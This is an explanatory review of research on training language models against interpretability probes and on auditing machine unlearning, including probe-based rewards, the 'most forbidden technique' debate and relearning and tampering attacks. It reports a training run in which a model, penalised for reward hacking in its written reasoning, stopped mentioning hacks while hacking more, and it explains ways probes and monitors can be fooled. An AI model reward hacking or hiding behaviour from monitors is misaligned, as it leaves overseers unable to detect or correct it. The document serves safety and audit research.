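The ranking score also can't detect what may be the easiest way to satisfy such a penalty, which is to lower every probe score by the same amount. Suppose toxic replies get a raw probe score of 2 and harmless ones −2, with a threshold at 0. If training shifts every hidden state so that all scores fall by 5, they become −3 and −7. The penalty is now close to zero and the probe flags nothing, but the model is as toxic as before. The ranking score is still perfect because the order hasn't changed. Wehner and Fritz suspect that something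 like this happened in their runs, and that resetting the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. This would be a very mild form of hiding, since it would fool an auditor who kept the old threshold but not one who checked it against a few labeled replies.

Preference training worked much better, cutting toxic replies by more than a third and leaving the probes almost intact. Surprisingly, training on the text classifier's choices damaged the probes more than training on the probes' own choices did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that to tell preferred replies from rejected ones, a model has to keep the features a probe reads, so the training would strengthen the signal. This is possible, but both versions of DPO show the model only pairs of texts, not hidden states or probe scores, so any incentive to keep those features would have to come entirely from which texts the probe picked.

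A simpler explanation is that a model trained on the text classifier's choices may have stopped producing obviously toxic replies. The same classifier decided which of the final replies counted as toxic, so those left may have been borderline cases and classifier mistakes, which any probe would find hard to rank. Wehner and Fritz also stress that the numbers are uncertain because they trained with only one random seed. If the probe scores rest on 100 replies, of which 11 are toxic, the standard error of the 0.866 is about 0.07. The gap between 0.866 and 0.938 would then be very weak evidence of a real difference, though the gap between 0.770 and 0.992 would be harder to attribute to chance.

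### Rewards from a frozen model

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to teach a model to correct its own false statements. They gave the model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3-12B-IT, questions that call for long factual answers on subjects such as biology, law and history.

The system has four probes. One marks each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates whether the model made the claim up. If the estimate is high enough, the model sees its claim again in a separate context and has to maintain, retract or correct it. The last two probes score the result, one for retractions and one for corrections. All four learned from labels by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, which searched the web to check claims. The reward for a correction is a product:

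reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma model grades the first two factors by reading the text. Because the factors are multiplied together, a gibberish correction gets no reward even if the probe scores it highly.

Prasad and colleagues ran a frozen copy of the original model over each correction and applied the reward probes to that copy's hidden states, never to those of the model being trained. They used the resulting score as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning for 360 steps. Grading every correction in the first 300 steps with Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probe rewards.

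The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. If the original model made 100 false claims, the trained one would make 90 without any help from the probes. Inserting each correction into the answer while the model is still writing it lowers the count to 55, because the model makes fewer false claims after reading its own corrections. The corrections then resolve a net 13 of those, leaving 42.

Of the 58% reduction, only the first 10 points are an improvement in the trained model on its own, and they are a by-product, because the reward applied to corrections and not to the original answers. The other 48 points require the probes to be running while the model writes. Some of those points require no training, since the original model got a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning. The 58% figure also includes a step in which the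 model writes 32 versions of each correction and the probes are used to pick the best, but leaving this step out made only a slight difference.

The 10-point difference doesn't seem to come from the model making fewer claims or from damage to its general abilities. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini picked the trained model's answer in 50.9% of a thousand blind comparisons. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed, except for MMLU, which fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

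The reward probes also still worked after training. Prasad and colleagues applied them to the trained model's own hidden states, used them to choose among 32 versions of each correction, and had Gemini grade the chosen ones. The success rate was essentially the same as when the probes were applied to the frozen copy, though the researchers checked this on only one seed. The probe scores remained useful under stronger selection, too. With corrections from the untrained model, the share that Gemini accepted kept rising as the number of candidates grew to 256, and ended nearly 15 points higher than when Gemma graded its own candidates in writing. That share should have leveled off or fallen if the top probe scores had mostly been chance errors.

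These results cover one behavior and a short training run. Most of the reduction in the model's own hallucinations occurred by step 300, but the rate of successful corrections was still climbing at step 360, so nobody knows how the probes would behave under much longer training. Prasad and colleagues say that further optimization could change the outcome.

A more troublesome limit is that the same tools produced both the training labels and the final grades. If many websites repeat a wrong date and Gemini accepts it, the probes learn to reward that date, the model learns to write it, and the evaluation counts it as a success. Prasad and colleagues audited labels by hand for such errors, which helps, but a grader not used to train the probes would provide a better test.

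### What the training signal can reach

The toxicity penalty and the feature rewards press on activations in different ways, and the expected reward shows why. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes text y, and r(y) the probe's score for that text. A small change in the weights changes the expected reward through two terms:

∇ Σ π(y)·r(y) = Σ r(y)·∇π(y) + Σ π(y)·∇r(y)

The first term changes which texts the model writes, and the second changes the probe's score for a given text. Direct optimization can use both, but the toxicity penalty used only the second because its texts came from a fixed dataset. Indirect optimization uses only the first. In *Features as Rewards*, the second term is exactly zero because the frozen copy's hidden states don't depend on the weights being trained, so the model can't increase its reward just by rotating its own representation. The probe scores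 used for the toxicity preference pairs didn't depend on the weights being trained either, because the probe scored the original model's replies before training began.

Reinforcement learning also tends not to reward a uniform shift in scores, which can satisfy a direct penalty. Suppose four corrections to the same claim score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Many methods subtract the average, 0.55, from each score, so the first correction gets a reward of +0.35 and the last gets −0.35. A change in the weights that raised all four scores by 0.05 would leave these rewards the same and get no credit, whereas a direct objective would credit it in full.

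Indirect optimization puts more pressure on activations when the probe is applied to the model being trained, because training then also reinforces the computations that produce high scores. Wehner and Fritz cite other work in which models trained against probes sometimes learned to evade them, depending on the kind of probe and the training set-up. The good results from frozen readers may therefore not hold when the probe is applied to the model being trained.

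Because the probe runs on a frozen copy, the model being trained can affect its score only through the text it writes. The model can still learn to write corrections that the probe scores too highly, perhaps because they sound specific and confident. Every learned reward has this problem. It is similar in structure to the adversarial images in the earlier detector studies, except that the optimizer searches over wording instead of pixels. In this case, the optimizer had only 360 steps and no gradient through the detector.

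Prasad and colleagues' own explanation for the success is that learning to correct errors was easier than learning to fool the probe. A toy model shows how much the relative difficulty could matter. Let g be how far the model has learned the good behavior and e how far it has learned to fool the probe, each from 0 to 1. Suppose either one alone can earn the full reward:

R = 1 − (1 − g)(1 − e)

If the two are learned at speeds a and b, then g grows at the rate a·(1 − e) and e at the rate b·(1 − g). As g approaches 1, fooling the probe has less and less to add, so e stops growing. When a is larger than b, it stops at

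e = 1 − √(1 − b/a)

If the good behavior is ten times as easy to learn as fooling the probe, e ends at 0.05. If it is only twice as easy, e ends at 0.29. If fooling the probe is ten times as easy, the good behavior gets stuck at 0.05 instead. So a probe only has to be harder to fool than the task is to learn. This is a much easier requirement to meet than being impossible to fool, though it may get harder or easier to meet as models get more capable.

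The rest of the loss affects this balance. Nothing in Prasad and colleagues' reward opposed accurate corrections. In the toxicity penalty runs, the main loss rewarded the model for predicting toxic comments, so becoming less toxic increased that loss, while shifting the probe's readings had almost no effect on it. Penalizing a persona vector during training on evil data creates the same conflict. Preventative steering reduces the conflict by supplying the trait from outside while the model fits the data, which may be part of why it works.

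### A penalty that reached written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a recent training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are solutions that earn a high grade without doing the task properly. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the model's output, so the accident didn't involve an internal metric. It is still a useful comparison, because developers read written reasoning for much the same purpose as they probe hidden states.

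Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) reproduces in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

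If the 26% rise applies to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% drop and could have mistaken an increase in hacking for a large improvement.

No gradient passed through a probe here, so indirect optimization can do this sort of damage. The damage was possible because the model could change the text used to compute the penalty without changing its solution. Leaving out a sentence about a shortcut doesn't hurt performance, just as rotating a fact's representation doesn't if the later weights rotate with it. In *Features as Rewards*, by contrast, the probe scored the correction itself, so the model had no separate description of the correction to change.

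### The "most forbidden technique"

Many people in AI safety think that developers should not train on interpretability at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training the most forbidden technique. Byrnes (2026) quotes both in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* and agrees with them about straightforward uses of the technique in language models.

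Mowshowitz argues that developers should train an AI only on its output, not on their analysis of how it produced that output. Developers use this analysis to learn that a model is misbehaving. If they train on it, he argues, they train the model to defeat the analysis, and they lose it in the cases where they most need it.

The argument holds only if training on the analysis produces substantial hiding along with any real improvement, and the developer has no other way to notice the hiding. The J-Access experiment and Google's accident support the first premise, at least as a warning about what can happen. The toxicity probes and the feature rewards don't, since most of those probes worked about as well after training as before.

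Supporters of a ban can reply that the argument depends mostly on the second premise. They want to keep interpretability as a held-out test. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and one who has trained on both can still look at hidden states. But if training has also targeted the hidden states and the bad behavior is no longer visible, the developer has nothing left to check. Supporters also worry that a company under commercial pressure may adopt a technique that seems to stop reward hacking, and assume that it doesn't teach the model to hide bad behavior until someone shows otherwise.

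Researchers who defend studying such training answer that interpretability is a collection of tools, which don't all fail at once. If training spoils a linear probe, a nonlinear one may still work, and a probe for one concept may survive training on another. They point out that all training optimizes some proxy, and they see no reason in principle to accept outputs as a target but not hidden states. They also question how much there is to lose, because nobody yet has a lie detector they would trust as a final test. And some things developers care about, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being observed, may be much easier to specify in terms of the model's internal states.

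Most of these defenders want experiments and are not asking companies to use the technique on their main models now. Some worry more about probes that the developer keeps refitting than about frozen ones. If a model is trained against a frozen probe, an auditor can probably fit a new one afterward, whereas constant refitting pushes the model toward representations that no probe of that kind can read. That is the goal in unlearning, where refitting is meant to keep knowledge from staying hidden in the model, but it could be the worst outcome for a trait the developer hopes to keep monitoring.

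Byrnes defends a different exception, for systems built more like brains. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward seems to depend on what the brain believes, which is a form of training on interpretability. Byrnes thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions fail, while rewards change only what the person wants. Byrnes therefore argues that the reward creates no gradient that directly distorts the beliefs it depends on.

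Language models have no such division, because the same weights hold both their knowledge and their tendencies. One suggestion in the discussion of Byrnes's post is to let interpretability-based rewards update only a part of the network that holds desires and not beliefs, if anyone can find or create such a part. *Features as Rewards* gets a similar separation more simply by running its probes on a frozen copy of the model, so the reward can't alter the hidden states used to compute it.

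Byrnes later added a correction that applies to both designs. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans available, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. Training would not create the second plan, but if the system happens to try it, it will get a higher reward and choose that plan more often from then on. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm could also earn slightly more reward than the others, and training could improve it from there.

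For toxicity and hallucinations, researchers could catch this by grading the outputs with a text classifier or a web search. Deception is harder to catch this way because successful deception looks like honest behavior from outside, so the arguments for and against training on internals are both strongest there. Wehner and Fritz name deception, sycophancy and reward hacking as the next behaviors to test. To be informative, such a test would need models in which the experimenters already know whether the behavior is present, for example because they planted the deception themselves.

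## An adaptive audit for unlearning and similar interventions

Once a developer has trained on a metric or used it to choose models, an auditor has to discount that metric and look for other evidence. The table describes an eight-step audit. Some steps have a published precedent, and the rest are inferences from results such as those of the J-Access penalty.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| State the claim and the threat model | Published, in Carlini and colleagues' checklist for image defenses |
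| Declare every metric used in training or selection | Inferred |
| Test each metric on a model trained to minimize it | Published for J-Access, inferred as a routine step |
| Refit readers and add one of a different kind | Published, mostly in work on removing demographic information |
| Run outcome tests such as relearning and quantization | Published, for example in *OpenUnlearning* |
| Give a gold model the same treatment | Published for probes and relearning, inferred for other tests |
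| Fix budgets and success criteria in advance | Budgets published as a recommendation, criteria inferred |
| Keep some measures held out and replace them once used | Holding out published, replacement inferred |

### What the developer claims and what the developer optimized

How strong an unlearning claim needs to be depends on who might try to recover the knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) match each kind of data with the weakest defense they consider meaningful. For copyrighted text, the model only has to stop reproducing it. For personal data, the traces in the hidden states must also weaken, because an attacker may try relearning. For hazardous knowledge, the model must be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, which none of the method families they review achieves.

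The last requirement is stricter than some developers need. A company that keeps its weights private can limit its claim to blocking users' access, as with RMU. The auditor should then test that claim and not let the company advertise removal. A testable claim of removal might be that an attacker with the weights, 128 texts and 16 training steps recovers at most 10 more of 100 held-out facts than the same attacker recovers from a gold model.

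Next, the developer lists every score that a gradient passed through, that set a reward, or that helped choose a model, a setting or a stopping point. This includes outcome tests used in any of these ways. For example, Xiao and colleagues remove the K most dominant directions from a hidden state before computing the unlearning loss. They tried seven values of K and chose one based on accuracy after relearning. That accuracy is also their main result, so it was no longer a held-out measure.

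The selection probably did little harm here. On cybersecurity, the five published settings all ended between 31.3% and 33.3% after relearning. On biology, the selected setting ended at 26.4%, and three of the others did better. Readers can check this only because the paper gives both the selection rule and the sweep.

*OpenUnlearning* allowed 27 tuning trials per method and defends tuning on the forget set itself. In ordinary machine learning this would amount to tuning on the test set, but in unlearning the forget set is exactly the data the developer wants to erase. That is a sound reason to tune on the forget set, but the tuned scores still can't serve as the final evidence.

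### Training a model against each metric

Adding a J-Access penalty to unlearning left open whether the model had hidden its knowledge or merely forgotten less thoroughly. An auditor can avoid that ambiguity by starting from the original model, which certainly has the knowledge, and training it to keep answering while the metric falls:

L = metric reading + λ·(error on forget-set answers)

If the reading drops to a passing level and the model still answers the questions, a developer could pass that metric without removing anything. This model is meant to test whether a passing score is evidence of removal. It isn't a realistic way to cheat, because an ordinary question would expose it. If the reading doesn't drop, the metric may be hard to cheat, or the auditor's optimizer may be too weak, as many attacks on image defenses were.

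The audit should put as much optimization pressure on the metric as development did. If developers used the metric only to help choose one of 18 settings, the auditor could use it to rank a few hundred models already known to have or lack the relevant knowledge, then check whether the top scorers lack it.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, provide a case in which the audit statistic and the training objective are the same thing. They want providers to be able to give users evidence of deletion. For each record, the provider computes how much less probable the answer has become:

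G = average over answer tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

When the gap G is 6, the unlearned model gives each token, on a geometric average, about 1/400 of its old probability. Tiwary and colleagues' auditability score is the chance that a random record from the forget set has a larger gap than a random record from the retain set. Some unlearning methods score poorly, so they add a training stage that raises G to 6 on the forget set and holds it near zero on the retain set. For one method, the score in a TOFU test rose from 0.680 to 1.000.

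In the full system, however, the original model still drafts every answer. The unlearned model is used only to compute the gap, and the system rejects drafts whose gap is too large. The system can therefore get a perfect auditability score while still using the original weights and all the knowledge in them. The score shows that the provider processed the requested records and not some others, but it is very weak evidence of removal, because the training stage would produce that score anyway.

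### Choosing readers

Refitting a probe on the finished model compensates for rotations, and a nonlinear probe covers some of what a linear one misses. Another kind of reader can compare whole neighborhoods of examples. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built a verifier for image classifiers from four measurements. For each forgotten picture, it compares the original and unlearned models by which units are most active, which way the hidden state points, which reference pictures are nearest to it, and how well pictures of the same class surround it.

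Any fine-tuning moves hidden states, so the audit runs the same comparison on retained pictures. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to find out how large a difference arises by chance. A model passes if at least two of the four measurements exceed that level. The verdicts were correct for 98.9% of requests to forget a class and 94.9% of requests to forget individual pictures.

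These measurements detect change, so training that only hides the information can also pass. Suppose training rotates only the forgotten examples' hidden states by 90 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The most active unit and the direction of the state both change completely, which is enough to pass, but all the information remains. Zhou and colleagues' verifier would be useful for catching a provider who did nothing, but an auditor who wants to know whether the information was removed would still need a refitted probe.

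Any new reader also needs a positive control, so an auditor should first try it on the original model. If the reader can't find the facts there, its failure to find them after unlearning isn't evidence that they were removed. *OpenUnlearning* tried reading layer 11 of its unlearned models with an output layer taken from a gold model. The probed models did badly on everything and nearly every metric got a perfect or near-perfect robustness score, so *OpenUnlearning* dropped the test as uninformative.

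### What tampering with a model predicts

Outcome tests measure whether someone can recover the knowledge by any route, so auditors don't have to guess where the network stores it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison of such tests in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They made 64 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight methods, added one public model, and ran eleven attacks on each model. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by perturbing its activations, pruning weights or fine-tuning.

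The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for the best checkpoint from each of four methods. Guessing gives 25%. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of long answers.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
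| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

An auditor limited to prompts would have rated circuit breakers as almost unbreakable. Fine-tuning brought back most of the knowledge within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. Tamper Attack Resistance held out, but it left a model that can hardly write.

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering attacks predict how well prompt attacks will work, which matters for models whose weights stay private. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. The result held for 60 of the 65 when they repeated the comparison with private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team couldn't see. Milder tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, gave less extreme results that correlated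 with the success of prompt attacks. When they used four other attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack, the correlation was 0.83 if the four included tampering attacks and 0.77 if they didn't.

They compare this to testing a building with more weight than it will ever carry. The comparison is fair, but 64 of 65 is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the models are successive checkpoints from eight training runs on one base model. They also had no gold model, so some of what fine-tuning "recovered" may have been new learning. That error is harmless when estimating the most that attackers could do, but it would be unfair to a developer when testing whether knowledge had remained. New learning can't explain all of the recovery, though, because on six of the eight methods a single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points, and one step is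 unlikely to teach a model that much biology.

An adaptive audit also needs attacks aimed at the method under test. Xiao and colleagues designed such an attack against their own method. Because the method changes hidden states, they gave the attacker a copy of the original model. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model until its MLP activations match the original's on four-fifths of the forget set. Accuracy on the remaining fifth measures how much knowledge the attack recovers. The table gives this accuracy after ordinary relearning and after activation matching. The base method pushes MLP outputs away from their original directions and filters the gradients.

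| Method | Cybersecurity, relearning | Cybersecurity, matching | Biology, relearning | Biology, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 57.0% | 58.6% | 69.0% | 64.7% |
| Base method | 37.2% | 35.8% | 29.7% | 31.8% |
| Base method, dominant directions removed | 31.6% | 28.7% | 26.4% | 28.0% |

The paper's own method, in the last row, holds up best under both attacks. Few unlearning papers test their methods this way, and the result counts in the method's favor. But the paper describes the matching attacker as strictly stronger than an ordinary one, and in three of the six comparisons it recovered less. An attacker with more access should recover at least as much, and the same sanity check exposed broken attacks on image defenses. The matching attack replaced the ordinary training signal with a new one, so an attack that used both signals might recover more than either attack did.

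Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, takes much less computing and can undo unlearning when the weights have barely moved. If rounding allows only multiples of 0.1 and unlearning changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. For this reason, *OpenUnlearning* ran its quantization test only on models unlearned with a low learning rate. A model whose weights moved further can easily pass the test, so passing is little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

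*OpenUnlearning* advises saving such stress tests for the last audit before release, because they require access to the weights and a lot of compute. Another reason to save them is that a developer who runs the relearning test every week will start choosing whatever does well on it.

### When the test teaches the answers

The main objection to relearning tests is that fine-tuning may teach a model the facts that the auditor then counts as recovered. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed this with Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. They fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about those authors, and its accuracy on other questions rose significantly, although it had no prior knowledge of the authors to recover.

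Phi-1.5 might have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, how the benchmark's writers tend to phrase correct answers, or real facts about the authors. The question set has ten questions for each of 200 authors, so unless the split keeps all of an author's questions on the same side, a model can learn facts from one question that help it answer another. Whatever the cause, an auditor who saw the same rise in an unlearned model would have blamed the unlearning.

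Prompts can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues' 100-token adversarial prompt raised RMU's biology accuracy to about 54%. Feng and colleagues estimate that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and that about 1,430 bits would be enough to encode the answers. This shows only that the prompt had room for the answers. The search that produced the prompt used fewer than ten questions, so the prompt could encode answers to other questions only if they came from the model.

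Their follow-up experiment is more convincing. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted, then used that model and seven questions to optimize a prompt. The prompt raised the accuracy of the original model, which had never trained on the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%. It may have carried answers over from the overfitted model, or it may just have made the original model better at multiple choice. Either way, a higher score isn't reliable evidence of recovered knowledge.

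Results also depend on the answer format. With the adversarial prompt, the RMU model wrote the right answer only 26.3% of the time, less than half as often as it picked the right letter. Fine-tuning restored accuracy when Feng and colleagues scored the letter, but not when they scored the probability of the full answer text, especially for NPO models. So some of the recovery reported in relearning tests is probably a recovered ability to pick letters. Scoring letters doesn't always make unlearning look weaker, though. RMU looked worse than its rivals once Reisizadeh and colleagues' probe wrote out whole answers. An auditor should test with both formats and report both results.

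The best control for new information is a gold model that gets the same fine-tuning texts, settings and number of attempts, because anything it learns must be new to it. If there is no gold model, a model older than the data can be used instead, as Phi-1.5 was, though differences in ability make the comparison less precise. Randomly generated facts, like the birthdays that Deeb and Roger used, also help, because nobody can infer one from another.

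Other controls limit what the test can teach in the first place. Feng and colleagues want every evaluation to declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attacker may put in. The auditor can fine-tune on text unrelated to the topic, or change activations without updating any weights. A different safeguard is to look for the shortest prompt that makes the model reproduce a text, and compare the lengths:

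compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

A ten-token prompt that produces a 60-token passage gives a ratio of 6. The prompt is too short to contain the passage, so most of the passage must come from the model. A high ratio shows that the text is still in the model, but a low ratio doesn't show that it's gone, because the search may have missed a shorter prompt.

### Thirty facts and twelve

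Suppose an auditor picks 100 facts that the unlearned model no longer answers, fine-tunes it on other facts from the forget set, and tests it again. It now answers 30 of the 100. A gold model gets exactly the same fine-tuning and answers 12. The excess recovery is

30 − 12 = 18 percentage points

Suppose also that the audit plan, written beforehand, tolerates an excess of 10 points. Without the gold model, the auditor would compare 30 with 10. The 95% margin of error on 30 out of 100 is about 9 points, so even the low end, 21, is well over the limit, and the model clearly fails. With the gold model, the excess is 18 points with a margin of about 11, a range from 7 to 29. The model almost certainly kept some of the facts, but the auditor can't yet say that it kept more than the plan allows. With the same rates on 400 facts, the range would narrow to between 12 and 24, and the model would fail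 after all. (If the facts come in groups, say twenty about each author, the true margins are wider.)

If the gold model had answered 28 of the 100 and the audited model had still answered 30, the excess would have been 2 points and the test would have shown no sign of hidden knowledge.

Leaving out the gold model can also make unlearning look more successful than it was. If a badly damaged model gets 5 facts right after fine-tuning and the gold model again gets 12, the gap suggests that the damaged model has trouble learning anything, so the relearning test had little chance of exposing hidden facts. Without the gold model's score, the 5 would look like excellent unlearning. The auditor can check for this damage by teaching both models facts that neither has seen. If the audited model learns them more slowly, its score of 5 isn't good evidence of removal.

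The excess is also not quite the number of hidden facts. The fine-tuning may have taught the audited model some facts that it had already kept, and those count only once. If being hidden and being easy to learn are unrelated, the hidden share p satisfies

1 − (1 − p)·(1 − 0.12) = 0.30

which gives p = 0.20, or about 20 facts instead of 18.

Treating the audited and gold models the same way includes using the same rule to choose which result to report. Xiao and colleagues smooth the accuracy curve over the whole relearning run and report its highest point, which is a sensible way to avoid underestimating an attacker. But the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck, and so is the best of several learning rates. An auditor who takes the best of nine attacks on the audited model but runs only one on the gold model will find an excess even when none exists. Gold models also differ from one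 another. Three of Yong and colleagues' ten never relearned the class, so a single gold model is an unreliable reference.

### Rules set in advance and tests used once

The 10-point limit is only meaningful if the auditor chose it before seeing the 18-point result. Otherwise someone who wanted the model to pass could set it at 20. The plan should also fix the number of fine-tuning steps and texts, the learning rates to try, the answer formats and the lowest acceptable general ability. It also helps to compare methods at equal forgetting, as Xiao and colleagues did for their method by matching checkpoints that scored about 24% on cybersecurity before relearning. After relearning, their version scored 32.6% and the base method 38.9%, so different starting points don't explain the improvement.

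A held-out measure stays held out only until the developer learns the result. Suppose a model that should fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits ten versions that differ only in unimportant ways, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. After each audit, the auditor should therefore move the used test to the list of declared metrics and bring in another. The auditor can easily replace the facts being tested, but replacing the kind of test is much harder because there aren't many kinds.

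Secrecy protects held-out tests but makes the results hard to reproduce. Zhou and colleagues withhold their control examples and pass threshold from the provider until it has submitted the model. The norms for image classifiers suggest a compromise in which the method is public and only the random choices are secret. An auditor could release the code and pass criteria, hold back which facts are in the test, and publish those facts afterwards. This works for facts about invented authors. Bioweapons questions may never be safe to publish, in which case other researchers would have to take the result on trust or repeat the audit under the same restrictions.

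### Refusals and character traits

Some of these findings also hold for models trained to refuse harmful requests. Che and colleagues ran their attacks on nine such models and again found that fine-tuning was usually more effective than prompting. With so few models, they couldn't tell whether the success of one kind of attack reliably predicts the success of the other.

A trait such as toxicity has no natural gold model, since a model trained without any toxic text would differ in many other ways. The developer also wants the probe to keep working, so an auditor could fine-tune a copy of the finished model to bring the trait back and check whether the probe's reading rises. If the replies turn toxic and the reading stays low, training has made the probe unreliable. A rising reading would be reassuring but not decisive, because fine-tuning might restore the trait in its old form, which the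 probe can detect, even if the original intervention had hidden some of it in another form. This test is an inference from the unlearning work, not an established practice.

### What the audit costs and what outsiders can check

The gold model is the most expensive part of the audit, and may be too expensive to train for a large commercial model or a broad topic such as bioweapons. Before training, a developer could instead generate 200 random facts, include half of them in the training data, and later unlearn them along with the other material to be removed. The half left out of training would serve as a control without a separate model. But random facts added by the developer may be easier to remove than knowledge spread over thousands of documents, and this method can't be used on models that have already been trained.

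A failed attack is weak evidence that unlearning worked, because the attack itself may be weak. Certified unlearning methods guarantee that deleting data makes the model almost indistinguishable from one that never had it. Formally, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely in one case as in the other, apart from a small allowance. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes an auditor that tries to tell the two cases apart and converts its success into a lower bound on ε. For methods without a certificate, the bound often exceeded 50 to 60. Since e⁵⁰ is about 5 × 10²¹, a bound that large means effectively no protection. Certified methods gave very small bounds, which is consistent with their guarantees but could also mean the auditor was weak. A failure is more informative if the same attack succeeds on a model whose hidden facts are known.

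People outside the company have a harder time verifying a deletion. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides them into those that test behavior and those that examine parameters, and outsiders can usually do only the first. Behavioral tests may not detect even an honest deletion. *PRUNE* (2025) points out that a model retrained without someone's data often gives much the same answers about that data as before, because it can infer them from the remaining data. A dishonest company can also pass these tests, since it controls the model's outputs.

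Access to the internals helps, but the auditor then has to trust something else. Zhou and colleagues' verifier needs both the original and the unlearned model, and it relies on the extraction software to report the hidden states accurately. Tiwary and colleagues leave the calculation to the provider. They want the weights kept confidential, because anyone who obtained them could use the widened gap to find the deleted data. They also cite work showing that a provider can forge training records by reordering the data, and other work finding that membership tests on language models give weak and confounded evidence.

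An auditor with full access can test the model the company hands over, but can't confirm that customers get the same one or that the company has destroyed every copy of the original. In Tiwary and colleagues' design, the company has to keep the original because the system needs it to write the answers.
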